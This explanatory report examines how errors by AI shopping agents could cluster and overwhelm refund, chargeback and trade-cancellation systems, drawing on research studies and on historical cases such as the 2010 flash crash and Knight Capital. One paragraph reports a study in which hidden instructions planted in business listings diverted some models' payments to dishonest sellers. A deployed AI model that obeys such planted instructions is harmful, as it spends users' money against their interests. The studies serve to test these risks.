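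The economic model in *Three Ceilings* (2026) assumes that as AI models improve, one-off errors disappear faster than errors the models have in common. If that is right, better assistants will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will happen at the same time.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, studied a task closer to purchasing than exams or forecasts. They simulated a freight market in which 50 agents chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to one carrier, which was the most common first choice of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models alike. Splitting the agents among the three companies' models had no clearly detectable effect on how concentrated the requests were. Picking a popular carrier isn't an error, but if that carrier had been a bad one, most agents would have picked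 it on the same day.

### The same update

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured the effect of a model update. They built a mock online shop with eight products in each of eight categories and asked agents to buy something suitable for a typical person. While they were writing up the results, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, so they reran part of the experiment with the same products. One Fitbit watch's market share fell by about 25 percentage points, and a different office lamp and a different toilet paper became the bestsellers.

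Those are changes in preference, since no toilet paper is the correct choice, but other tests in the same shop did have a right answer. When one item had a slightly higher rating than otherwise identical items, Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed to choose it 6.7% of the time, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, failed 28.7% of the time. But when one item was 1% cheaper than the rest, the failure rate fell from 21% with the older model to 0.5% with the newer one. An update can therefore make an agent better at one task and worse at another, for all its users at once.

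In the invented example, an update that raised the error rate from 0.4% to 5.4% for one day would be enough to cause that day's 54,000 errors.

### The same tool, feed or page

Faults in shared data can affect agents whatever model they run on. Suppose many agents use one service to convert yen into dollars, and that service misplaces a decimal point. A hotel room that costs $400 a night will appear to all of them to cost $40, and a more capable model may do no better unless it checks the rate elsewhere. The Quoine trades began in a similar way, when a program lost its feed of outside prices.

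Even accurate data can lead agents to make the same choice. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents had to send jobs to one of two services with limited capacity. A shared record correctly stated that service A had just completed a job. In one condition, all nine remaining agents, which ran on the model Haiku, chose A, although the best result required some to choose the other service. If each had chosen A at random with 81% probability, they would have completed an average of 7.3 out of a possible eight jobs, more than they actually did. Each agent's choice was sensible, but the agents had identical instructions and couldn't see each other's choices.

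A misleading web page affects some models much more than others. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where agents bought restaurant meals and building work for customers. They planted fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions in the descriptions of some businesses. Hidden instructions often diverted every payment by GPT-4o and two smaller models to the dishonest business, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tricks.

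Honest wording can have a similar effect. When Allouah and colleagues rewrote one mousepad's title without inventing any features, its share of purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points among agents running on GPT-4.1 and by 5.3 points among those on Claude Sonnet 4. It did not change significantly among those on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using a variety of models therefore offers some protection against a bad page but little against a wrong exchange rate.

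However, all the models in Microsoft's market accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never the third. A dishonest seller that replied fastest could have won orders from customers whichever model they used. The experiments date from 2025, and newer models may accept the first offer less often.

### Agents that react to one another

Agents can also start a burst by copying each other, even if they begin with different opinions. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 168,480 agents, running on 13 models, to recommend songs from a list of 48 new ones. Some agents saw only the titles and lyrics. Others also saw how often earlier agents in their group had recommended each song, and some of these saw the songs ranked by popularity.

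For all 13 models, when the agents saw ranked lists, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts. The agents' recommendations departed from independent judgement about four times as far as people's choices did in a similar experiment published in 2006. In 15 of 16 groups, people also tended to drift back towards the songs they would have liked anyway, while the agents showed no consistent correction. The comparison is rough because the people listened to music and the agents read lyrics. More capable models copied less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result.

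Bestseller badges and review scores are the shopping equivalent of a recommendation count. If agents' purchases raise a faulty kettle's ranking, other agents may buy it because of that ranking. Trading programs also reacted to one another, much faster, during the stock market crash of May 2010.

Agents can also fail together because they compete for the same thing. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of several researchers an agent and made the agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. A single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64%.

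Experiments covering only Claude models suggest that a second agent running on the same model is a poor substitute for an independent check. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested teams of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, on building software to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for software the same model built alone. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap was only 3 points. On the sepsis task, agents in teams tested the finished software less often and were less likely to try to fix the problems they found. Having them review each other's work did not reliably help, though making one agent responsible for safety often did.

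### What spreads errors out

Differences among customers and models make bursts of mistakes less likely. Customers want different things from different shops, and an agent that misreads clothing sizes does no harm to someone ordering printer ink. Models also choose different products. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25%.

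This variety lowers ρ, but at a million purchases a day ρ has to be very low before bursts stop mattering:

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of daily errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 0.0001 | 710 |
| 0.001 | 2,230 |
| 0.01 | 7,050 |

A company that expects 5,000 errors could probably cope with a standard deviation of 710, but one of 2,230 would be much harder to manage. The true value for agents' purchases is unknown. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that agents' demand is more uniform than people's, but describes the effect on total demand as underexplored.

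Markets can also spread agents across more sellers. In Ezaki and colleagues' simulation, the favourite carrier ran out of capacity and raised its prices, so agents tried cheaper newcomers. Showing the agents how much capacity each carrier had left cut concentration by a third. Higher prices help when too many buyers want the same thing, but not when 50,000 people receive the wrong size of shoe from 3,000 different shops, since no shop sees anything unusual.

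Staged releases are a more direct defence. If the provider in the example first gives its faulty update to 1% of customers, the update handles 10,000 purchases a day and causes about 540 errors instead of 54,000. The provider would normally expect about 40 errors from that group, so the fault should stand out if someone can see the errors. A failed payment shows up in seconds, but a customer may not notice that an agent bought a ski jacket for a trip to Lisbon until the parcel arrives. By then, the provider may have released the update to everyone. Staged releases also don't catch faults in a currency feed or a merchant's page, which can change at any time.

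The benchmark evidence may also overstate the problem. Kim and colleagues' figure of 60% covers only cases where both models were wrong, so it can't be used as ρ in the formula. Every model in their study also answered the same questions, whereas shoppers mostly ask for different things. The closest case in shopping is the launch of a new games console, when a million agents read the same listing.

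## What happens when claims arrive faster than they can be decided?

When claims arrive faster than an office can decide them, a backlog builds, and it shrinks only as fast as the office's spare capacity allows. An office that normally works near capacity can therefore need months to clear the backlog from one bad day. Meanwhile, claims pass their deadlines, and some firms that owe refunds may run out of money.

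### Why one bad day takes months to clear

Take the invented assistant from the previous section, which makes a million purchases a day and gets 5,000 of them wrong. Suppose every mistake becomes a claim on the same day, and a single office handles them all and can decide 6,000 a day. The backlog follows a simple rule, except that it can't fall below zero:

backlog tonight = backlog last night + claims received today − claims the office can decide in a day

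Then a faulty update raises the error rate to 20% for one day. The office receives 200,000 claims, decides 6,000 and has 194,000 left. The provider fixes the fault by the next morning, but 5,000 ordinary claims still arrive every day. The backlog therefore shrinks by only 1,000 a day and takes 194 days to clear.

The number of days is the backlog divided by the spare capacity, which is the gap between what the office can decide and what it normally receives:

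| Claims the office can decide per day | Share of capacity in use on a normal day | Days to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 5,200 | 96% | 974 |
| 5,500 | 91% | 389 |
| 6,000 | 83% | 194 |
| 7,500 | 67% | 77 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 38 |

The smallest office in the table has 87% of the capacity of the one in the example but takes five times as long to recover. The largest recovers in just over five weeks, but few managers would pay for an office where half the staff have nothing to do on a normal day.

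If the office takes claims in the order they arrive, it decides the last of the 200,000 after about 33 days, so no customer has to wait 194 days. The delay also affects people who never used the assistant, if the same office handles their claims. A woman whose card is stolen 100 days after the faulty update joins a queue of 94,000 claims and waits about 16 days. The office could protect her by deciding new claims first, but some victims of the update would then wait the full 194 days.

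It hardly helps if customers notice the mistakes at different times. If the extra claims arrive evenly over 30 days, the longest wait falls from 33 days to about 28. The office still catches up on the same date, because it has the same extra work and the same spare capacity.

Hiring would help, but not quickly. Mastercard's *2025 state of chargebacks* (2025), which uses research by the consultancy Datos Insights, reports that US card issuers need one employee for every "$13K-$14K" of disputes a year. That probably means 13,000 to 14,000 disputes, not dollars, since the same report puts the cost of processing a dispute at about $10. If so, one employee decides about 54 disputes per working day, and the office in the example has about 110 staff. To clear its backlog in 30 days, it would need about 100 more people trained in the card networks' rules, and it would have no work for them after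 that.

### What happens at the deadline

When a claim reaches its deadline undecided, the rules may pay the claimant, reject the claim or simply let it wait. Each outcome puts the loss on someone different:

| At the deadline | If the claim is valid | If the claim is not valid |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant wins | The merchant or bank pays what it owes | The merchant or bank pays what it doesn't owe |
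| The claimant loses | The claimant loses money she is owed | Nobody loses anything |
| The claimant waits | The claimant goes without her money, perhaps for months | The merchant may have money tied up |

Card disputes mostly favour the claimant. A merchant that does not answer a chargeback in time loses it. According to Mastercard, US merchants contest about 54% of chargebacks and the issuers win the rest. Many merchants choose not to contest. Large online and subscription merchants surveyed for Escalent's *Chargebacks* (2026) reported spending an average of $82 internally and $46 in outside fees on each chargeback, often more than the disputed product is worth. But they also complained that tight deadlines left them too little time to gather documents. In a surge, merchants would probably have to leave more disputes unanswered, including some they could have won.

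Issuers also have deadlines, and one that files a chargeback too late under the network's rules may have to credit the cardholder and collect nothing from the merchant. If the 200,000 claims were all debit card disputes subject to Regulation E's limit of ten business days, the office would decide 60,000 in time, and the bank would have to give provisional credit on the other 140,000 while it investigated. At $100 a claim, those credits would total $14 million. The rule spares customers the wait by having the bank lend them the money, which works as long as the bank has enough.

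A claimant loses by default if she misses the deadline for undoing a mistake, or if she complains on time and the company closes her complaint without reading it. Credit bureaus treated most of the complaints they received in 2021 in much the same way, as described below.

Where the rules set a deadline but no consequence for missing it, the claimant waits. She is in effect lending the firm the money it owes her, usually without interest, and she loses it if the firm fails.

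### When the merchant can't pay

Faster decisions don't help if nobody can pay the claims. Merchants in the four countries Mastercard studied reported an average chargeback of $94, so 200,000 chargebacks would total $18.8 million. If the faulty purchases were spread evenly over 3,000 shops, each shop would owe about $6,300, and most would survive. If a misleading product page had led every agent to buy from one seller, that seller would owe the whole sum, possibly after it had already paid its suppliers and couriers.

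Acquirers must cover what a merchant can't pay, so they hold part of the merchant's takings in reserve until the period for disputes has mostly passed. Suppose an acquirer keeps 10% of each day's sales for 180 days. A shop that sells $50,000 a day would have $900,000 in reserve, enough to cover about 9,600 chargebacks of $94 each. That is plenty for a shop with a few dozen disputes a week, but it covers less than a twentieth of the 200,000.

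An acquirer that sees a shop's disputes climbing can demand a larger reserve, but this takes cash from the shop just when it has refunds to pay, and could cause the bankruptcy the acquirer feared. The acquirer also cannot use one shop's reserve to cover another shop's chargebacks.

### Penalties for having too many disputes

Card networks also penalise merchants and acquirers with high dispute rates. The rules are meant to catch fraudulent or careless sellers, but they could punish a shop for faults in its customers' agents.

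Visa (2025) runs a monthly check called the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program. For purchases made without the physical card, it adds up the month's fraud reports and disputes and divides them by the number of settled transactions. These thresholds apply in the US, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region:

| Who is over the limit | Ratio | Fee per dispute or fraud report |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% to just under 0.7% | $4 |
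| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% or more | $8 |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.5% or more | $8 |

The merchant threshold was 2.2% until 1 April 2026. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026) still gives that date for the programme, so the lower limit appears to be current. The limits apply only above 1,500 disputes and fraud reports a month. The fee figures come from *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* by the payment processor Checkout.com, which adds that Visa charges nothing the first time a merchant or acquirer goes over a limit within 12 months.

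Suppose a shop settles 100,000 online Visa purchases in a month and has 400 disputes and fraud reports, a ratio of 0.4%. Then a fault makes one AI assistant place 1,200 orders twice. The shop only fills the orders it receives, but the customers dispute the duplicates. If the shop's total sales stay at 100,000, its ratio rises to 1.6%. Unless this is its first breach in a year, it owes $12,800 in fees on top of the chargebacks.

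The shop could reach the limit with only 550 duplicate orders if each were counted twice. This can happen when a customer says she never authorised a purchase, because her bank may both report it as fraud and file a dispute. According to *Visa's Updated VAMP Program*, a guide by Forter, which sells fraud prevention, chargebacks count towards the ratio even when the merchant isn't liable for them.

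Merchants can also be fined because of other merchants' disputes. If an acquirer's total exceeds its own limit, the fines apply to any of its merchants with a ratio of 0.5% or higher, according to PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026). An agent's errors at a few large shops could therefore cost a smaller shop money even if no agent had bought anything there. Acquirers under this pressure review more accounts, hold more funds and sometimes drop merchants, according to Evidora's *Visa Just Lowered the Chargeback Threshold* (2026), another vendor guide.

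Visa's formula leaves out disputes that the merchant settles before they become formal, but its published exclusions don't mention mistakes by a buyer's agent. It is therefore safest for merchants to refund quickly and ask few questions, which suits honest customers but also makes dishonest claims easier.

### Airline refunds in 2020

No surge of errors by AI agents has yet tested these rules, but surges of other claims have tested similar ones. In the three cases below, people kept their formal rights but waited longer, received something other than money, or got a decision made with little thought.

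In spring 2020, governments closed borders to slow COVID-19, and airlines cancelled most of their flights. In *Air passenger rights during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), the European Court of Auditors estimates that about 50 million tickets were cancelled in the EU between March and May. EU law entitles passengers to a refund within seven days when an airline cancels a flight, or within 14 days if the flight is part of a package holiday.

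Airlines hit both limits at once. They had designed their refund systems for a low volume of requests, and many staff were absent. They were also short of cash because almost nobody was booking new flights. Some stopped the automatic refunds they normally paid through travel agencies. Others sent passengers vouchers without asking, or left broken refund links on their websites.

Governments helped companies delay refunds. Fifteen member states let package holiday companies depart from the refund rule, and Italy and Greece did the same for airlines. The Dutch transport minister told the national regulator not to enforce the rule until mid-May. Vouchers let airlines keep cash but moved the risk to passengers, most of whom would have lost their money if their airline had failed. Passengers of Romania's main airline could not redeem their vouchers after 12 months.

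Most airlines started paying refunds in June. The auditors' most detailed figures come from Portugal, where the main carriers cancelled 5.5 million tickets in 2020. By the end of the year they had refunded 60% of them and converted 28% into vouchers, with no assurance that the passengers had agreed. Another 5% were unresolved, and for the remaining 7% the passenger had found another flight or not pursued a refund. Delays were longest from June to September, at 31 to 59 days.

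The legal right to a refund survived, partly because the European Commission refused to relax it and took action in July against countries that had suspended it. Member states also gave airlines and package holiday companies €34.7 billion in aid, which the auditors list among the reasons refunds resumed, although member states did not make the aid conditional on airlines refunding passengers.

Passengers who had booked through a travel agency often fared worse. The auditors describe a man who bought flights from Strasbourg to Réunion on an agency's website. The agency and the airline each referred him to the other, and a year later neither had paid him anything. Someone who buys through an AI agent could face the same problem if the shop and the agent's provider each blame the other.

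### Payment protection insurance

British banks had more money than the airlines and still missed their deadlines. For years they had sold payment protection insurance (PPI) alongside loans and credit cards, which covered the repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost a job. Many of the people who bought it didn't need it or couldn't have claimed on it. By April 2020, customers had made more than 32.4 million complaints and firms had paid over £38 billion, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator.

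The FCA set a final deadline of 29 August 2019 for new complaints and advertised it for two years. This ended the matter but also concentrated the claims. Firms received 3.7 million complaints in the first ten months of the campaign and 8.9 million in the last 14, including 1.4 million in August 2019 alone. A single deadline for everyone can create a surge of claims even when the errors were made years apart.

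Firms normally have eight weeks to answer a complaint. They took longer than that on 24% of the PPI complaints they closed in the first half of 2019 and 44% in the second, according to the FCA. The share rose to 84% in the first half of 2020 and 93% in the second (FCA, *Aggregate complaints data 2020 H2*). The figures count complaints when firms close them, so the later ones partly reflect firms working through their oldest cases. Some people who complained just before the deadline faced a wait of up to a year (Mason, 2019, *Banks may take until next summer to respond to last-minute PPI claims*).

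A customer whose bank missed the eight-week limit could take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free alternative to the courts. This gives the customer a remedy, but in a surge it moves claims from the banks' queues to the ombudsman's.

Other parts of the system worked well. Firms upheld 54% of PPI complaints in the first half of 2019 and 50% in the second, which shows no sign that they began rejecting claims wholesale to save time. Customers who won received interest. The regulator also had firms accept simple enquiries about past policies up to the deadline. If a firm found a policy, it had to turn the enquiry into a complaint, even if the deadline had since passed. More than a million people's claims went ahead that way.

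The banks could afford this because they were large and the payments were spread over many years. A shop that had to refund a year's sales in a month would have neither advantage.

### Credit-reporting complaints

A company can also keep up with its deadlines by giving each claim less attention. The CFPB forwards Americans' complaints about financial companies to those companies, which have 15 days to respond, or 60 if they ask for more time. It received about 352,400 complaints in 2019 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Of the 2025 complaints, 88% were about credit or consumer reporting, and most of those concerned the three big credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which keep the records that lenders use to judge borrowers.

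Companies answered 99.6% of the complaints they received in 2025 on time, but by mid-2025 all three credit bureaus were taking an average of more than 50 of the 60 days allowed, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). The CFPB also found that the bureaus had sent nearly identical versions of some replies more than 1,000 times.

An earlier episode shows that complaints can be closed faster without being handled better. In 2021 the bureaus failed to review most of the complaints the law required them to review, because of unsubstantiated suspicions that third parties had been involved. The CFPB (2023) found that they closed complaints faster as a result. The share in which they reported giving any relief, usually a change to the credit report, fell from nearly 25% in 2019 to less than 2% in 2021, according to the CFPB's announcement of its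 findings.

Reported relief has since recovered. In 2025, companies said they had given non-monetary relief in 40% of credit-reporting complaints. The CFPB said in June 2026 that companies had been using different definitions of non-monetary relief, so it is hard to know how many errors were corrected.

The CFPB has also made complaining harder. Since February 2026, people must first dispute an error with the credit bureau and wait up to 45 days, or the agency may stop processing their complaint, as Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* explains. In June the agency decided to count complaints as backlog only after 30 days, which reduces the reported backlog but not the number of undecided complaints. A proposal would also cut the team that handles complaints by 40% from its size in early 2025, according to WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB*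 (2026).

The case for these hurdles depends on how many complaints are genuine, which is disputed. The CFPB blames much of the increase on credit repair companies, social media influencers and AI tools. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says the numbers reflect real mistakes in people's credit reports, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. Both could be right, since a tool that makes complaining easier can increase both false complaints and true ones that people would not otherwise have filed.

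### Have agents caused a surge yet?

Nobody appears to have recorded a surge of refund claims or chargebacks caused by agents' mistakes. The closest evidence is the growth in complaints to the CFPB, but the concern there is that agents write the complaints, not that they cause the errors behind them. The agency says the recent growth coincides with large language models and AI agents that help "bad actors" flood the system, but it gives no figure for how many complaints these tools wrote. Complaints also nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so agents can't explain the whole trend.

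Chargebacks were rising before agents did much shopping. Mastercard's 2025 report forecast 261 million worldwide in 2025, worth $33.79 billion, and 324 million in 2028, worth $41.69 billion, so the number would grow by about 7.5% a year. Such forecasts are uncertain. In March 2024 Mastercard expected 337 million chargebacks by 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Worldpay Partner to Prevent Merchant Chargebacks*, but a Mastercard page published after the 2025 report, *What's the true cost of a chargeback in 2025*, projects 286 million for that year.

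The world's banks and merchants handle 261 million chargebacks a year, or about 715,000 on an average day. The 200,000 claims in the example would add 28% to one day's total. The system as a whole could absorb that increase if the work could be shared out, but it can't be, because each claim goes to a particular issuer and merchant.

A smaller rise in claims might go unnoticed. Mastercard's report divides merchants' chargebacks into fraud by strangers, fraud by customers, disputes without fraud and small sums written off, with no category for an agent's mistake. According to TechRound, the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, has warned that agents could overwhelm dispute systems if they keep ordering duplicates or misunderstanding instructions.

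There is better evidence that the number of claims depends on how easy they are to file. Mastercard reports that US issuers receive 30% to 40% more disputes when customers can file them online or in an app. The office in the example normally receives 5,000 claims a day and can decide 6,000. If its customers began filing 30% more, it would receive 6,500 a day, and its backlog would grow by 500 claims a day, even without a faulty update.

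## What happened when stock exchanges had to cancel trades in bulk?

On 6 May 2010, thousands of US share trades took place at absurd prices within about 20 minutes. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of them but let stand many others that they would probably have cancelled on an ordinary day. Rules approved that September made this a policy. In general, the more stocks an error affected, the worse a price had to be before an exchange would cancel the trade. Exchanges have since come to rely mainly on preventing bad trades.

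### How a $40 share sold for a cent

Many of the traders in the crash were programs following instructions in conditions their owners had not foreseen, though none were AI agents. Share prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company's program kept sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, though the company had once spent five hours on one at least as large, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the official findings by the trade publication FOW.

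High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. By 2.45, orders to buy the contracts had shrunk from $6 billion that morning to $58 million. The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

Many individual shares hit their lowest prices after that pause. Some of the firms that normally stand ready to buy had withdrawn, leaving only "stub quotes", which are offers to buy at a cent or sell at $100,000. Firms posted these to meet a formal duty to quote prices and never expected anyone to accept them. Stop-loss orders probably made the falls worse. These are instructions to a broker to sell at whatever price is available once a share falls to a set level, and that day the only price available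 was sometimes a cent.

Bids for Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and stock markets respectively. Shares in Procter & Gamble, one of the largest US companies, fell about 37%. By 3 pm, most prices were close to their 2:40 levels.

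### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

As the market closed on May 6, 2010, officials from the exchanges agreed on a common standard for cancelling trades. They would cancel any trade made between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2.40, the SEC's chair told Congress five days later (Schapiro (2010), *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*).

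The CFTC and SEC counted 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities. The shares involved had been worth $212.4 million at 2:40 p.m. In the five weeks before the crash, exchanges had cancelled an average of about 118 trades, apparently per day.

Traders that afternoon could not have known that the cutoff for canceling trades would be 60%. The existing rules set much lower minimum percentages but let the exchanges choose a higher one. For an error in one or a few stocks, they typically chose 10% to 20%. BATS, one of the exchanges, later said the announcement took so long because the exchanges had to agree on the percentage.

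The choice mattered a great deal to people who had sold at bad prices but not at absurd ones. About 70% of the affected securities were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share. The two agencies published the number of ETF trades at each size of loss, so it is possible to work out roughly how many a different threshold would have covered:

| Threshold | ETF trades at least this far below the 2.40 price |
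|---|---|
| 60% (the one chosen) | 11,080 |
| 30% | 15,420 |
| 20% | 19,134 |
| 10% | 32,741 |

A 10% threshold would have covered about three times as many of these trades. The roughly 21,700 trades at 10% to 60% below the earlier price stood. Their sellers received about $64 million less than they would have at 2:40 p.m. prices, assuming each loss was at the midpoint of its range, though some of that reflects the general fall in the market.

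The 60% cutoff had some merit, because few trades were close to it. More than 9,000 of the 11,080 trades were at prices that had fallen by at least 90%, and almost nobody could argue that the cancelled prices were real. But someone who sold Procter & Gamble at its low got nothing back, because the exchanges cancelled no trades in the 30 companies of the Dow Jones index.

### Why the prospect of cancellation kept buyers away

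Cancelling a trade reverses the seller's loss by taking away the buyer's purchase, and the buyer may already have acted on it. Suppose a trading firm buys 1,000 shares at $20 when they had been worth $40, and resells them ten minutes later at $38, expecting to make $18,000. If the exchange then cancels the purchase but not the sale, the firm owes 1,000 shares that it doesn't have. With the price back at $40, it has to spend $40,000 to deliver shares it sold for $38,000, so it loses $2,000.

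If the exchanges had used their typical threshold, they would have cancelled the $20 purchase and let the $38 sale stand. A firm that had seen them do so before had reason to stay out of the market, even though its buying would have helped to stop the fall. In the official findings that FOW quotes, firms said the risk that exchanges would cancel their trades was one factor in deciding whether to keep trading.

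Fear of cancellation was one reason among several, and nobody measured how much it mattered. An SEC adviser who worked on the investigation described others in a speech that October, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010). Firms told the investigators that they had hit their own limits on risk and losses, or that they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Berman found it remarkable that the whole market could not produce $25 million to buy Procter & Gamble shares at a 23% discount. Fear of cancellation might help explain this, because 23% was beyond the usual threshold for cancelling trades, so a buyer could not be sure of keeping the shares.

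A correction system can therefore make an ongoing error worse if people hold back because they don't know what will be reversed. Card payments carry a milder version of this risk. A shop that expects a wave of chargebacks may stop accepting agents' orders, including the correct ones.

### The thresholds of September 2010

On 10 September 2010 the SEC approved nearly identical rules for twelve exchanges and for FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, so that traders would know in advance which trades would stand. Under these rules, described in the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010), an exchange compared the price of a trade with a reference price, usually that of the last sale before it. How large the difference had to be to justify cancelling the trade depended on how many securities had suspicious trades within five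 minutes or less.

Suppose a share worth $40 sells for $34, which is 15% too low:

| Securities affected | Threshold | Price at which a $40 share qualifies | The sale at $34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to four | 10% for shares up to $25, 5% up to $50, 3% above $50 | $38 or less | Cancelled |
| Five to 19 | 10% | $36 or less | Cancelled |
| 20 or more | 30% | $28 or less | Stands |

A woman who sold 500 shares at $34 would get her shares back if the error was isolated. If the same fault had hit 20 other stocks in the same few minutes, she would be $3,000 worse off, even though her trade was just as bad and she could neither see nor influence the size of the event.

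The order doesn't explain why 20 stocks called for 30%, but its reasoning about other trades suggests an answer. The SEC described cancellation as an extreme step, suitable only when a price was so far from the market that both sides should have noticed something might be wrong. (Lord Mance's test in *Quoine v B2C2* also depended on what a reasonable trader would have realised.) A buyer should suspect a mistake when one share drops 15% and nothing else moves, but the same drop may be a fair response to bad news when the whole market is falling. A mass cancellation also disrupts many more people's plans at once.

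The exchanges had to review trades on their own initiative when an event affected five or more securities. Unlike with a card payment, the woman would not have to notice the error or complain about it.

The thresholds for five or more stocks applied only where there was no trading pause. Since June 2010, exchanges had been halting trade in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes. A few trades could still happen before every exchange had stopped, and their reference price was the price that had triggered the pause. If the $40 share triggered a pause at $36, the exchanges would cancel sales at least 5% below that, at $34.20 or less. The sale at $34 would then just qualify for cancellation, however many other stocks were falling.

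### What the critics said

The SEC received nine comment letters. Most supported clearer rules, but several argued that the new ones would still leave traders uncertain. The investment manager BlackRock and a firm called CSS pointed out that the exchanges could still choose a different reference price in some events, and a 30% threshold is of little use to traders who don't know which price it is measured from. BATS replied that it needed some discretion because the last sale is sometimes a bad reference price. During a long fall in prices, for instance, the last sale may itself be an error.

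Four firms wanted the exchanges to correct the prices of the trades instead of cancelling them. In the earlier example, the firm that bought 1,000 shares at $20 would keep them but pay something closer to $40 a share. It would lose its windfall but would not owe any shares. This approach compensates the seller while letting the trade stand, which is useful when other people have already acted in reliance on it. However, it forces the buyer to pay a price it never agreed to, perhaps for shares it would not have wanted at that price.

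The Investment Company Institute, which represents mutual funds, saw that traders could abuse the rules. If errors had affected 19 stocks, a trader who had bought cheaply could cause an error in a 20th. The threshold for cancelling trades would then jump from 10% to 30%, and he could keep purchases that would otherwise be cancelled. The SEC answered that it would pursue manipulation and watch how the rules worked in practice.

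Another trade group objected to the treatment of trading pauses. A trade in a $40 share normally qualified for cancellation at $38, but after a pause triggered at $36, the price had to fall to $34.20. This roughly doubled, or more than doubled, the range of bad prices at which trades would stand. The SEC replied that the pause should prevent most such trades.

The investment manager Wellington argued that exchanges should cancel trades only in extraordinary circumstances and focus on blocking bad orders. The SEC called the new rules a "productive first step" and approved them for a three-month trial, which the exchanges kept renewing for 12 years.

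Knight Capital, a large broker, was one of the four firms that preferred adjusting prices. It also criticised the rules, wanting exchanges to apply general principles instead of fixed percentages. The best-known test of those rules came two years later and involved Knight.

### Knight Capital

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran this system, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on.

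The old function originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the system and did not retest the function. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, orders reaching the eighth server activated the function, and it kept trading because the counter no longer stopped it when an order was filled.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

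Knight's staff had several chances to stop it. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the old function before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order.

While trying to fix the problem, Knight's engineers rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because those servers then began running the old function too. A rollback helps only if the earlier state was safe, and an engineer in a hurry may not know whether it was.

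Cancelling trades helped Knight very little. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks, those whose prices had moved at least 30%. That threshold applied because the event affected far more than 20 stocks and began at the opening, when the single-stock trading pauses were not yet in effect. In at least 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, so a lower threshold could have covered many more stocks.

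Even with a threshold of 10%, trades in most of the stocks would have stood. Knight's main mistake was trading too much, but exchanges cancel trades because of their price. Its losses averaged about $115 per trade, or $1.16 per share. The people on the other side had bought or sold at prices that mostly looked normal, and had no way of knowing that Knight didn't want the shares.

Agents could easily make errors of this kind. If a shopping agent orders the same $30 kettle 40 times at the usual price, each order looks ordinary on its own, and a correction system that checks orders one by one could pass all 40.

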